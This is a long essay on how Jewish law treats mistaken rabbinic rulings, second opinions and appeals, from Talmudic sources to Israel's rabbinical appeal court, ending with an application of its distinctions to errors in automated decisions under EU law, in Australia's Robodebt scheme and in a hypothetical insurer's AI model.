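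The Tosafists denied that any such teaching existed. In the text reproduced in David Arias' Hebrew lesson on Sefaria, they read the citation as a rhetorical question. They then followed Rav Yudan, who reversed the story so that Rabbi Ammi had forbidden the thing first and was the one who took offence. The reversal preserves their view that a later sage may always be stricter, but Rabbi Simon's annoyance is easier to understand without it.

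Some authorities fit neither position. The Rosh accepted the forbidden status but read the Palestinian Talmud literally, so he held that a lenient ruling also becomes fixed once it has taken effect. His student Rabbenu Yeruham accepted the status too, but held that a greater scholar could remove it.

### When the first sage missed an explicit source

Both schools make an exception for rulings that contradict explicit law. If the sage who forbade the goose contradicted the Mishnah, another sage may permit it. According to ibn Adret, such a ruling never created a forbidden status. On Rava's reading, Rabbi Tarfon's ruling on the cow likewise had no force.

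According to the Rosh, the cook should tell the second sage which sage forbade the goose and ask what he thinks, rather than present the question as new. If the second sage believes his colleague was wrong, he argues with him. If he can prove an error from the Mishnah or the words of an Amora, he makes his colleague retract. If he merely finds the lenient reasoning more convincing, he tells his colleague that he disagrees, but he does not permit what his colleague has forbidden.

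Yitzchak Berkovits, whose lecture sources appear in a Hebrew sheet on Sefaria, points out that this procedure is hard to explain as a matter of respect. Asking one scholar to check whether another has overlooked a Mishnah is highly disrespectful. The procedure makes better sense if its purpose is to learn whether the goose ever became forbidden.

In the Rosh's case, the second sage only prefers a different argument. If prevailing practice is also against the first ruling, that ruling is a weighing error, and authorities disagreed about what happens then. The Tosafists on Avodah Zarah allow the second sage to get his colleague to retract the ruling. Shabbetai ha-Kohen read Ra'avad, Nahmanides and ibn Adret as keeping the object forbidden even in this case, so a cook would have to throw away a goose that nearly every other rabbi would have let her eat.

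David ibn Zimra also held that if a sage permits something by misjudging between opinions, his colleagues should reverse the ruling and forbid it, even against his will. The sage himself may not rely on his lenient ruling either, since most authorities consider it mistaken. Ibn Zimra acted on this view in a case of his own.

### Isserles on persuading the first sage

Moses Isserles brought these opinions together in a gloss on Yoreh De'ah (242:31), the part of the Shulchan Arukh on ritual law. He rules that a sage may not rely on his own judgment between opinions to permit what a colleague has forbidden. The sage may permit it if the colleague contradicted explicit law, or if the sage has a tradition that the colleague was wrong. If the colleague misjudged between opinions, the sage may argue with him "until he retracts". The questioner may therefore consult a second sage, provided he mentions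 the first ruling.

Isserles also holds that once a sage has permitted something and the ruling has taken effect, another may not forbid it because he weighs the opinions differently. These rules apply only to the case already decided. If the cook finds a needle in another goose next month, any qualified rabbi may decide as he thinks right.

Shabbetai ha-Kohen objected to two parts of this. Isserles took the idea of persuading the first sage from Nissim, who proposed it in theory but wrote that in practice he could not oppose "the fathers of the world". Shabbetai ha-Kohen found it strange to adopt as law a view that its author would not act on. He also rejected the protection for lenient rulings, because most medieval authorities based the rule on the forbidden status, which gives no reason to stop a later sage from being stricter.

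His objection about Nissim is strong as a matter of precedent. Berkovits suggests that Isserles thought a retraction cancels the ruling from the beginning, so that no forbidden status remains, but finds no medieval source for this. *Hokhmat Adam*, a later code, takes a middle course. If the second sage has no proofs, the goose stays forbidden even if the first sage gives in. This prevents a persistent colleague from removing a prohibition by wearing the first sage down.

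Maimonides, the *Tur* and Karo do not mention the rule. Yechiel Michel Epstein, who wrote the *Arukh ha-Shulhan* in the nineteenth century, thought that Maimonides and the *Tur* considered it obsolete. He wrote that the rule concerns disputes of pure reasoning, and that once the Talmud and the codes were widely available, every ruling was based on some text. Yehuda Herzl Henkin, a more recent authority whom Fixler cites, replied that a rabbi with many books needs more judgement, because he has to choose between them. Henkin's description fits the cook's situation better, since two rabbis can each cite a respected code and still disagree about her goose.

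### A greater rabbi, and a ruling nobody accepted

In Frankfurt, two rabbis argued over whether the rule applies to a greater scholar. A Prussian law of July 1876 allowed Jews to leave their local community without leaving Judaism. Samson Raphael Hirsch ruled that the city's Orthodox Jews had to leave its Reform-dominated community, but most of them refused. When Seligmann Baer Bamberger, the rabbi of Würzburg, said publicly that they did not have to leave, Hirsch answered that one sage may not permit what another has forbidden.

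According to Jewish Vues' *The Interfering Rabbi*, Bamberger replied that a rabbi recognised as greater is not bound by a lesser one's mistake. He added that Hirsch's ruling had never taken effect, because most of the community had rejected it. Hirsch argued that most authorities based the rule on the questioner's implied vow, which even a greater rabbi cannot undo.

The implied vow is a weak basis for a ruling addressed to a whole city, since most people there had never asked Hirsch anything. *The Interfering Rabbi* also finds good support for Bamberger's point about acceptance, including a responsum by Tsevi Ashkenazi (the Hakham Tsevi). Talmudology's *Avodah Zara 7a ~ Shopping for a Psak* quotes his biographer, Yosie Levine, on the same position, that other authorities may still give their opinions until people have acted on the first sage's ruling. Someone who wrote to several rabbis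 at once was therefore starting a discussion among them, and each could assume his answer would not be the last.

### Purchases made on mistaken advice

A ritual ruling can still cost someone money. Suppose Dinah asks a sage whether a butcher's meat is kosher. He says it is, she buys it for five coins, and then learns he was wrong. The notes to the Shulchan Arukh on Sefaria record a dispute over whether the butcher must take the meat back.

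Shabbetai ha-Kohen held that the purchase is void and the butcher returns the five coins if the sage contradicted explicit law, but that the purchase stands if the sage misjudged between opinions. In the second case, the sage compensates Dinah if she had merely accepted him as her adviser, but owes nothing if he is a recognised authority. Jonathan Eybeschutz disagreed in *Tummim*, holding that even then the purchase is void and the butcher must refund her.

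Shabbetai ha-Kohen treated the sage's advice like a court's judgment, which fits his general view that the law of mistaken judges is the same for money and ritual cases. But the butcher was not a party to Dinah's question, and it is odd that his right to keep the coins should depend on how the sage went wrong. Eybeschutz's result is easier to explain as an ordinary mistaken sale, because Dinah bought the meat to eat and cannot eat it, whichever kind of error the sage made.

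If the error was in weighing opinions, though, the butcher can argue that he sold Dinah nothing defective, because a respectable opinion still permits the meat. Under Isserles' gloss, Dinah might not even have a loss, because once a lenient ruling has taken effect, a later sage can't forbid the meat just because he weighs the opinions differently. Shabbetai ha-Kohen rejected that protection, so on his view she may be left with meat she can neither use nor return.

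Meiri thought that a sage who answers ritual questions should only state his opinion and leave the owner to act on it. If the sage forces a doubtful owner to feed his meat to dogs, he must pay if he was wrong, whereas a licensed judge who enforces a mistaken money judgment is exempt. Nissim gave a qualified sage the same exemption as a judge. Fixler suggests that this difference explains their views on second opinions, since a binding ruling might make something forbidden in a way that advice does not. This explanation fits Meiri's view but fits Nissim's less well, because Nissim preferred to explain the rule by respect and deferred to Ra'avad's school only in practice.

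### Ovadia Yosef and rulings against Karo

Ovadia Yosef, a Sephardi chief rabbi of Israel in the twentieth century, held in his *Taharat ha-Bayit* that even a great scholar may not reverse a lesser rabbi's decision unless it contradicts explicit law. Epstein had been inclined to let the greater scholar reverse it even without such a contradiction, because his reasoning is more likely to be right.

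Yosef nevertheless allowed a rabbi to overturn a ruling given to a Sephardi if that ruling followed Ashkenazi authorities against Joseph Karo. Suppose a Sephardi woman asks an Ashkenazi rabbi about a stain, and he declares her impure because Isserles is stricter than Karo. Another rabbi may declare her pure, although the first ruling would be correct if she were Ashkenazi.

Yosef relied on jurisdiction, though he could perhaps have called this an explicit-law error, since Karo counts the codifiers' words as explicit law. He described Karo as the *mara de-atra*, or local rabbinic authority, of all Sephardi Jews. According to Sefastia's *Appealing a Halachic Decision*, the later version of Jachter's article, Epstein allowed a local rabbi to reverse a decision that someone else issued in violation of his authority. Yosef's argument extends this power from a town to a community spread over many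 countries, and from a living rabbi to one who died in the sixteenth century.

This extends the argument considerably, because a living local rabbi can hear the facts and change his mind, while Karo's position is fixed in a book that other rabbis have to interpret. But the argument does explain why the Ashkenazi rabbi's learning makes no difference. He could have understood Isserles perfectly and still had no authority to apply Isserles's view to a Sephardi woman.

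## Who may reopen a ruling: the same court, another court, or a court of appeal

Normally the court that made a mistake corrects it, but the judge may refuse to listen, or he may have died. The litigant then needs another court, and its judges may turn him away under a Talmudic rule that one court does not inspect another's work.

### The rule against inspecting another court

The rule appears in Bava Batra 138b, in a discussion of *halitzah*, the ceremony that frees a childless man's widow from marrying his brother. Rava held that a court may perform it only if the judges know the widow and her brother-in-law. The Talmud explains that the first court has to be certain who they are because, when the widow wants to remarry, a second court will rely on the first without checking who took part in the ceremony.

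Bleich, in *The Appeal Process in the Jewish Legal System*, points out that the passage allows a second court to trust the first but does not forbid it to investigate. Maimonides' version has the same ambiguity. He writes that a court never examines another court, because it assumes the judges were competent, but he does not say what happens if it is given a reason to doubt them.

Meir Abulafia limited even this trust. In a passage quoted in Bnei David's Hebrew source sheet on appeal, he lets judges assume that an earlier court handled common procedures such as halitzah correctly, but he thought they should worry about mistakes in matters that most courts seldom see.

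The Rosh applied the rule more strictly. When someone asked him to decide an orphan's case that eminent judges had already decided, he asked why another decision was wanted. He offered only to explain anything unclear in the ruling or to consider new claims. According to a collection of his short responsa, if a court clears a defendant and the plaintiff sues him again elsewhere, the defendant need not appear, and the second court may not listen to the plaintiff.

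Joshua Falk took the same position, which Bleich traces to a Mishnah about the calendar. Rabban Gamaliel's court accepted two witnesses to the new moon, although Rabbi Dosa thought they were lying. Rabbi Joshua agreed with Rabbi Dosa, so Rabban Gamaliel ordered him to come with his staff and money on the day Rabbi Joshua had calculated as Yom Kippur. Rabbi Dosa then told Rabbi Joshua that if they examined Rabban Gamaliel's court, they would have to examine every court since Moses.

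This is a good argument against reopening cases without a reason. It cannot rule out every correction, because Mishnah Sanhedrin allows courts to reverse mistaken rulings in monetary cases.

### Rava's instruction about his own verdicts

Rava told his students Rav Papa and Rav Huna son of Rav Joshua to bring him any verdict of his that they could refute and, after his death, neither to tear up such a verdict nor to learn from it (Bava Batra 130b-131a). This instruction shows that he expected other judges to read his verdicts critically.

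Commentators disagreed about what kind of refutation Rava meant. Rashbam, Rashi's grandson, thought Rava meant errors of reasoning, which implies that a judge may withdraw a ruling because he has changed his mind about an argument. *Nimmukei Yosef* took Rava to mean errors of explicit law, since a judge who has reconsidered an argument cannot take back his ruling.

Nissim of Gerona also limited the instruction to explicit law, which made its second half puzzling. If Rava's verdict contradicted a Mishnah, the law required reversing it, yet his students had to leave it alone after his death. Nissim explained this by the respect students owe their teacher. In a later case, even an identical one, they could rule as they thought right.

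On this explanation, a borrower whose judge has died may do better before a stranger than before the judge's students, because a stranger owes the judge no special respect and so has less reason to leave an obvious mistake in place.

### When another court may act

Bleich reconciles the two passages by treating the rule against inspection as a presumption that the first court was competent. A litigant can rebut that presumption by identifying a specific error, but not by merely hoping for a better result elsewhere. Once he has rebutted it, any properly constituted court may hear him. The ruling remains valid until a court reverses it, and someone who accepts money under it before then is not a thief. Bleich adds that the reversal is retroactive, which is the only reason his account is consistent with Rava's view that a ruling against explicit law never had any force.

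Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian authority of the early nineteenth century, used the same distinction. A communal rabbi had ruled that nobody should accept the oath of a man who had committed a grave transgression. After the rabbi died, a colleague from another city wanted to set the ruling aside. The community's records gave neither the evidence nor the rabbi's reasoning, so Sofer let the ruling stand. He would have been willing to overturn it if someone had found a mistake.

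Under this approach, a ruling is easier to overturn if the judges wrote down their reasons. Ovadiah Hedaya, a twentieth-century authority, accepted that result because a second court cannot be certain the first court erred without knowing its reasons. Bleich finds Hedaya's logic sound, but thinks it implies that litigants should have a right to written reasons.

Other authorities rejected the compromise, one favoring more review and the other less. David ibn Zimra thought the rule against inspection suited the Talmudic period, when judges knew the law better, and that courts in his own day should check each other's rulings. Simeon ben Zemah Duran held that a ruling can be reversed only if the court that gave it still exists and admits its error. Under Duran's rule, the borrower in the sabbatical-year case could not get a new judgment after his judge died.

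Duran could cite Rav Nahman's treatment of judges who had wrongly enforced a payment. Rav Nahman told them to undo the ruling themselves, rather than reversing it for them, and threatened to take their mansions if they refused. On the other side, Bleich lists Alfasi, Zerahiah ha-Levi, the Rosh and Abulafia as allowing a greater scholar to correct an error of law even if the original judge will not admit it.

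Bleich's solution works best when a ruling contradicts explicit law, because the second court can compare the ruling with the Mishnah and see that they conflict. If the judge is said to have followed the wrong side of an open dispute, the second court may have little to offer except another opinion. A third court could then add one more, which is close to what Rabbi Dosa feared.

### Communities that allowed appeals

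Several communities avoided the problem by giving one body the power to review rulings. In 1432, a synod in Castile allowed any litigant to appeal to the chief rabbi appointed by the king. The appellant had to declare that he believed in his case and was not trying to delay payment, and he paid the costs if he lost. An Italian enactment of 1676 gave litigants eight days to appeal. The reviewing scholars summoned the judges to explain their decision, and apparently did not hear the parties again. In Moravia, litigants had forty-eight hours, and the case had to be worth at least ten gold coins.

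Bulgaria set up a court of appeal in 1900. A plaintiff who had won before his local court objected when the defendant wanted to argue the whole case again without new evidence. The responsa collection *Hoshen ha-Efod* agrees that ordinary law supported the plaintiff, but holds that a community may change the procedure by enactment. It adds that the appeal did not insult the local judges, because they knew about the enactment when they took the case.

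Bleich distinguishes this kind of rehearing from an appeal that alleges a specific error. A community needs an enactment to give losing litigants a second hearing of the same arguments. On his analysis, it can let them point out a mistake of law without one, although it may use an enactment to decide which court hears them.

### The appeal court of 1921

The strongest pressure for a permanent court of appeal came from the British, who governed Palestine after the First World War. *Weber in Jerusalem* (Schlesinger, 2024) describes the debate that followed. In June 1918, the Zionist activist Mordechai Ben-Hillel Hacohen complained that rabbinical courts had no proper procedure and no appeals, and that this alienated modern people. In November 1920, a committee under Norman Bentwich, the attorney-general, pointed out that Jerusalem's Jewish communities ran separate courts with their own traditions,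 and that no higher authority could settle the conflicts between them.

The government refused to recognise the rabbinical courts' jurisdiction unless they accepted an appeal court. The rabbinate of Jaffa replied that Torah law had no place for one. The High Commissioner, Herbert Samuel, nevertheless urged the plan on the assembly that met in early 1921 to prepare the election of a Chief Rabbinate Council. The assembly apparently took no formal vote on it, but the new council established the court within months of being elected.

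Haim Hirschensohn, a rabbi in Hoboken, New Jersey, had already written a long defence of the idea. He distinguished between moral authority, which people obey out of a sense of religious duty, and governmental authority, which a state enforces. Jewish courts had operated without a state and relied on moral authority, so they had never needed appeals. A modern Jewish state would need them, and he thought the Talmud contained material for building them.

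Hirschensohn found support for a court of appeal in Rav Nahman's answer about a court "greater in wisdom and number". But Rav Nahman was speaking of greater scholars, and the members of an appeal court might know less than the judge they overruled. Hirschensohn replied that a court can also be greater because of its office.

Schlesinger calls this use of Rav Nahman revolutionary because jurists traditionally did not follow his answer. Bleich says that a rejected opinion is a poor foundation for an institution. Alfasi and the codes did reject Rav Nahman's answer, but the Rosh and Zerahiah kept it as law. Hirschensohn's boldest step was therefore to base authority on office instead of learning, which neither the Rosh nor Zerahiah gives much support for.

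Ben-Zion Uziel, then a rabbi in Jaffa, answered him in 1919. He agreed that Jewish law permits a court of appeal but thought it would do harm. In his view, a judge in other legal systems has done his duty once he applies the code, even if the result is unjust, but a Jewish judge must look for a just result. Litigants trust a Jewish judge because they recognise his wisdom and piety, and Uziel thought appeals would teach them to distrust him. They would behave like merchants in a market, each trying to deceive the court and then turning to another one.

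Uziel was right that a higher court changes how people see a lower one, and English judges had made a similar argument against criminal appeals. His claim that devoted judges rarely err is less convincing, since the sages discussed judicial mistakes at length and told stories about great scholars' mistakes, including Rabbi Tarfon's. According to Yeshiva.co's *Reasons, Appeal, and Just Judgments*, Uziel later accepted that rabbis could not ignore a public that wanted appeals, and that a community could introduce them by agreement if judges wrote clear reasons for their rulings.

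Ultra-Orthodox opponents still rejected the court of appeal. A pamphlet that circulated in Jerusalem in 1920 said the court came from gentile law and contradicted the Torah. Hayyim Sonnenfeld, who led the opposition to the Chief Rabbinate, used the issue to attack the rabbinate as a whole. Simha Assaf, later a justice of Israel's Supreme Court, answered such critics with a history of earlier Jewish appeal courts.

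### How the court justified its power

Litigants soon objected to the new court, citing the old rule that one court does not inspect another's rulings. In the early 1940s, its judges answered that the Chief Rabbinate had created appeals by *takkanah*, a rabbinic enactment, and that everyone who came before a rabbinical court accepted the arrangement. In December 1944, they declared the enactment as binding as the Torah.

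Bleich notes that, under the argument from acceptance, a litigant could deprive his opponent of the right to appeal by announcing at the start of a case that he did not accept appeals. The argument from enactment does not have this problem, but it depends on the Chief Rabbinate's authority. In 1947 or 1948, the court declined to hear an appeal from the ultra-Orthodox Edah ha-Haredit, which did not recognise that authority. The court said that its regulations covered only the official courts.

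A decision from 1973 or 1974 added that regional judges know about appeals and therefore give their rulings on the condition that no appeal succeeds. Eliezer Waldenberg, a member of the appeal court, argued in a responsum that both the judges and the litigants begin with this understanding. The reasoning is attractive because it means the higher court does not override the lower one. But Bleich observes that a condition explains how a ruling can stand or fail, not how the appeal court can replace half of it with its own order.

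Supporters could avoid these difficulties when the appellant alleged a clear error of law, because older authorities already allowed courts to reverse rulings for such errors. According to Bleich, a litigant could have taken that kind of complaint to any competent court, and the enactment mainly required him to use the court of appeal.

The court did not extend the same reasoning to ritual questions. In the mid-1950s, it refused to hear an appeal about a Jewish father's conversion of his child against the non-Jewish mother's wishes. The regional court had only stated the religious law, and the appeal judges held that they had no authority over such statements.

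### Grounds and time limits today

The regulations of 1943 did not say what an appellant had to prove. Those of 1960 listed three grounds, and section 135 of the 1993 regulations, under which Israel's rabbinical courts now work, repeats them. Bleich's translation and his notes on the older law allow this comparison:

| Ground of appeal | Comparable older rule |
|---|---|
| An error in halakhah | Courts reverse explicit-law errors |
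| An error "visible to the eye" in judgment or in finding the facts | Authorities disagree about reversing weighing errors; Isaac ben Sheshet and Shabbetai ha-Kohen treat factual errors like errors of law |
| A defect in the procedure that affected the result | Bleich regards a decisive defect as an error of law |

An appellant who alleges an error of law only has to show that the court got the law wrong, while one who alleges an error of judgment must also show that the error is plain. The regulations thus keep part of the Talmudic distinction without making every error of judgment final. This is a middle course between the Rosh, who let rulings with such errors stand unless a greater court reversed them, and Alfasi, who often reversed them.

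The regulations' term for "judgment", *shikul ha-da'at*, is the phrase Rav Sheshet used for weighing opinions, but in modern Hebrew it also means judicial discretion in general. Bleich considers the Talmudic meaning and notes that Duran treated a ruling against the settled practice of local courts as an error of explicit law. On Duran's view, an appellant could challenge such a ruling on that easier ground, but Shabbetai ha-Kohen and Eybeschutz disagreed with him.

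Litigants have thirty days to appeal, according to Yeshiva.co's *Rejection of a Late Request for Appeal*. The period usually starts when the court gives its ruling, but if the court did not tell the parties the date in advance, it starts when they learn of the ruling.

Eretz Hemdah-Gazit, a network of private rabbinical courts, uses the same three grounds and the same thirty days. First, the head of a court that did not hear the case decides whether it deserves a fuller review. If so, three heads of courts hear it, and he may be one of them. Appellants pay an additional fee. The parties can waive the right to appeal before the case begins.

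### A Torah scroll that was not good enough

One of these screening decisions, in case 77036, shows how little room the grounds leave for complaints about judgment. In December 2013, a buyer ordered a Torah scroll from a scribe for 152,100 shekels including tax. The contract required it to be *mehudar*, of superior quality and not merely valid for use. After paying 113,780 shekels, the buyer ran short of money and tried to sell the scroll. Dealers told him it was not mehudar and was worth 70,000 to 80,000 shekels.

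The court appointed its own expert, who found badly formed letters and uneven writing, and valued the scroll at about 90,000 shekels after corrections. In their December 2017 ruling, the judges compared the scribe to a merchant who promises good wheat and delivers bad. They cancelled the sale and ordered him to return the buyer's money.

The hardest legal question was whether the buyer had lost his right to complain because he could have had the writing checked earlier. Alfasi and Maimonides let a buyer return defective goods even after a long time. *Maggid Mishneh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code, records an opinion that a buyer loses this right if he could easily have examined the goods. Falk followed that opinion, several later authorities rejected it, and some held that a court could not go against it to take money from a seller.

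The judges did not have to choose. They reasoned that even the stricter opinion would not apply, because checking a scroll requires an expert and buyers do not usually check one before it is finished. The sample sheets might also have been better than the rest, and the scribe had expressly promised superior quality.

The scribe asked for permission to appeal, and Rabbi Shlomo Ishon refused it in his decision of January 2018. He considered each of the scribe's three arguments:

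- **The court had not let him question its expert.** Ishon agreed that he had the right to do so, but he had only sent written objections and had never asked for a cross-examination. His objections were also mainly about the scroll's price, while the court had cancelled the sale because of its quality. There was no procedural defect, and questioning the expert would almost certainly not have changed the result.
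- **The court was wrong to find that the buyer had not waived the defects.** Ishon noted that the judges had discussed the various opinions at length and given several reasons why all of them supported the buyer. He found no error of law and no visible error of judgment or fact.
- **The court was wrong to find that the scribe had overcharged.** The judges had relied on their expert, whose opinion supported the buyer's own evidence. Ishon saw no visible error there either, and even if there had been one, it would not have affected the outcome.

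He did not decide the question of waiver afresh. The different grounds would have mattered more if the first court had ruled for the scribe. If it had applied Alfasi's short time limit for overcharging to defects, without noticing that he treats defects differently, the buyer could have shown Ishon the passage and alleged an error of law. If the court had instead deliberately followed *Maggid Mishneh* and Falk, the buyer would have had the much harder task of showing that a position with such respectable support was visibly wrong.

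### An appeal that came too late

In the High Rabbinical Court's ruling on the Bavli family, which had been litigating in various courts for sixteen years, the judges did not consider the grounds of appeal. The opposing lawyer had faxed the regional court's ruling to the appellant's lawyer, and the two met to discuss it. The official copy came a few weeks later. The appeal was filed within thirty days of the official copy's arrival, but more than thirty days after the meeting.

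The appellant argued that parts of the fax were illegible. The judges replied that the regulations require a party only to know about the ruling, not to have an official copy. They added that rabbinical courts do not usually insist on deadlines when they need to clarify a matter of justice, but the judges enforced this one strictly because the people involved deserved an end to the dispute.

This differs greatly from the older law of judicial error, which sets no deadline for showing a judge that he contradicted the Mishnah. The flexibility the judges described reduces the difference, since a court can still hear a late appellant with a serious complaint. But it also means that whether a ruling is final depends partly on how long the parties have been in dispute.

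### Judges who do not accept the higher court

Normally, only someone with an interest in the case may appeal. In 2014, a rabbinical court in Safed issued a divorce for a woman whose husband was in a coma, although Jewish law requires a husband to consent. Chief Rabbi Yitzhak Yosef published a long objection, but he could not reverse the divorce as an appeal judge because neither spouse had appealed. A stranger then filed an appeal, arguing that a mistaken divorce concerns every Jew. Israel's Supreme Court stopped the rabbinical appeal court from hearing it. In case 970/18, the Supreme Court explained that it does not regard itself as another level of appeal from the rabbinical courts. It intervenes in their decisions only in limited circumstances.

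Some regional judges still doubt that an appeal court can bind them. *Ha-Din veha-Dayan*, a periodical that publishes rabbinical court decisions, attributes this to the principle that one court cannot cancel another's ruling. It reports that the High Rabbinical Court complained in one decision of an "intolerable situation" because regional courts were treating its rulings as worthless.

Schlesinger describes judges who disobey appeal rulings because they are sure of their reading of the law, or think they are better scholars than the appeal judges. The Rosh might have sympathised with a judge who could prove his view, but the litigant who won the appeal still needs someone to carry out the decision. Ethics rules from 2008 therefore let a judge pass the case to a colleague if he cannot in good conscience follow the appeal ruling.

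## Applying the distinction to mistaken decisions by AI systems

When an automated system turns down a loan or an insurance claim, the customer, much like the borrower in the sabbatical-year case, has to find out why he lost and then persuade someone to decide again. A reviewer could then apply the Talmudic distinction. He would replace a decision that contradicts a written rule, but might let it stand, perhaps with compensation, if it is based on an unusual but defensible view.

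This use of the distinction is a proposal, not an established part of Jewish law. Two works on AI and Jewish law address other questions. In *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, Nevins (2019) asks whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf, such as work on the Sabbath, and whether a robot could perform a religious commandment. In *Don't Blame Me, It Was GPT*, Grossman (2025) asks who pays when lawyers file documents with citations that a chatbot invented.

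### What the law offers people who contest automated decisions

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Where Article 22 allows such a decision, the person can usually give his own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to credit scores that other companies rely on heavily (discussed by the law firm Arthur Cox, 2025).

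A person who does not know the reasons for a decision can hardly contest it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this problem in case C-203/22, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed that her credit was very good.

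An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, he also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union preferred a simpler explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step would be intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

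This goes further than Isserles' rule that a Jewish court need only write down the parties' claims and its ruling. But knowing how different data would have changed the score mainly helps her find a factual mistake, such as a wrong address. It is less useful for showing that the company applied the wrong rule to correct data.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' draft compromise appeared to drop that amendment. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the states had agreed on their position and would next negotiate the final text.

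The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems listed in an annex to the Act. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

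Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postpone the Act's Chapter III rules, which classify and regulate high-risk systems, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. For the systems in this annex, the Chapter III rules start on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

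A company could still argue that nobody can claim an explanation of a high-risk system's decision until the rules defining such systems apply. The Act will cover high-risk systems in use before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

Neither article distinguishes breaking a rule from judging badly. Article 86 provides only for an explanation. Article 22 lets a person contest a decision but does not specify which mistakes require a new decision. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, asks the EU to link explanations to enforcement and redress. The Talmudic distinction is one possible way to make that link.

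### Robodebt: an explicit-law error on a large scale

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same legal mistake in hundreds of thousands of cases. It was automated but used a fixed calculation and did not learn from data. The Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, some from as early as 2010.

The scheme relied on income averaging, which spreads yearly income evenly across fortnights, but entitlement to benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging would show $1,000 in every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden $13,000 and would receive a demand for repayment.

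The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the statutory rules for calculating income. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the inquiry, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time.

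*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and reached a $1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. The settlement covered refunds, cancelled debts and compensation.

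Both the Rosh and Maimonides would have a court treat these debts as void and return the money because the calculation contradicted the statute, whether or not the officials knew it did. The inquiry heard that some officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality, which is closer to defiance than to ignorance. Haim Shapira's objection to defining error as ignorance applies here, because that definition would protect defiant officials more than careless ones.

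Jewish law's procedure for correcting rulings would have worked less well for Robodebt than its rule about which rulings to reverse. In a Jewish court, the loser usually brings the judge the source that the judge missed. Few people with a Robodebt notice could have done this, because they would have had to know how the department calculated the debt and what the statute required. The department was also collecting the money for the government, so it was not a neutral judge.

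### An insurer's thousand decisions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI model to decide 1,000 home insurance claims of €500 each. The model pays approved claims automatically. An audit then finds 150 mistakes.

Sixty decisions contradict the policy's text. For example, the model refused a claim for a burst pipe, which the policy expressly covers. The other 90 concern wording that allows two readings, such as "sudden damage", which may or may not include a slow leak. Human examiners usually follow one reading, and the model followed the other.

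| Mistake | Wrongly refused | Wrongly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the policy's text | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Departs from the examiners' usual reading | 50 | 40 | 90 |

If the policy corresponds to the Talmud and the examiners' habit corresponds to prevailing practice, the 60 mistaken decisions are explicit-law errors and the 90 are weighing errors. A reviewer reverses the 60 under both the Rosh's and Maimonides' rules. The insurer then pays €20,000 to the 40 customers it wrongly refused, and the 20 customers it wrongly paid return €10,000.

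The results for the 90 depend on what kind of judge the model resembles. The table assumes that no greater court is available and that the money is still recoverable.

| The model counts as | The Rosh | Maimonides |
|---|---|---|
| A licensed expert | All 90 decisions stand, and nobody compensates the losers | The insurer pays 50 customers €25,000, and 40 customers return €20,000 |
| A layman whom both sides accepted | All 90 stand; whoever answers for the model owes 50 customers €25,000 and the insurer €20,000 | The insurer pays 50 customers €25,000; the 40 payments stand, and whoever answers for the model owes the insurer €20,000 |

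Maimonides treats the layman's two kinds of mistake differently because a refusal transfers no money, while an automatic payment resembles a judge handing over the money himself.

If the insurer is liable for its own model's mistakes, the payments in the second row are the same under both schools. The 50 customers receive €25,000, either as compensation or because the reviewer reversed the refusals. The other 40 keep their €20,000, and the insurer bears that loss because it would owe the compensation to itself. The choice between the Rosh and Maimonides therefore matters only if the model counts as an expert. In that case, the 50 customers receive nothing under the Rosh's rule, even though most examiners would have paid their claims.

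An expert's protection is hard to justify for a model that contradicts the policy in 60 of 1,000 cases. The model looks more like a careless judge, and Simeon ben Zemah Duran would let a community bar such a judge from sitting alone. Like that judge, the model could still help decide cases alongside others, such as human examiners.

The insurer's interest in the outcome is another reason for doubt. The closest case is a litigant who accepts his opponent's father as judge. Under the Shulchan Arukh, he may start again elsewhere if the judge made a mistake. The insurer could reply that its customers signed a binding contract, but they agreed to a decision that follows the policy. By this reasoning, all 90 customers whose claims were wrongly refused could get a new decision, whichever kind of mistake the model made.

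### Running the knowledge test on a model

The Rosh's knowledge test depends on what a judge would have done had he known of a source he missed. A human judge has to guess at this, but a reviewer can give a model the missing source and run the case again.

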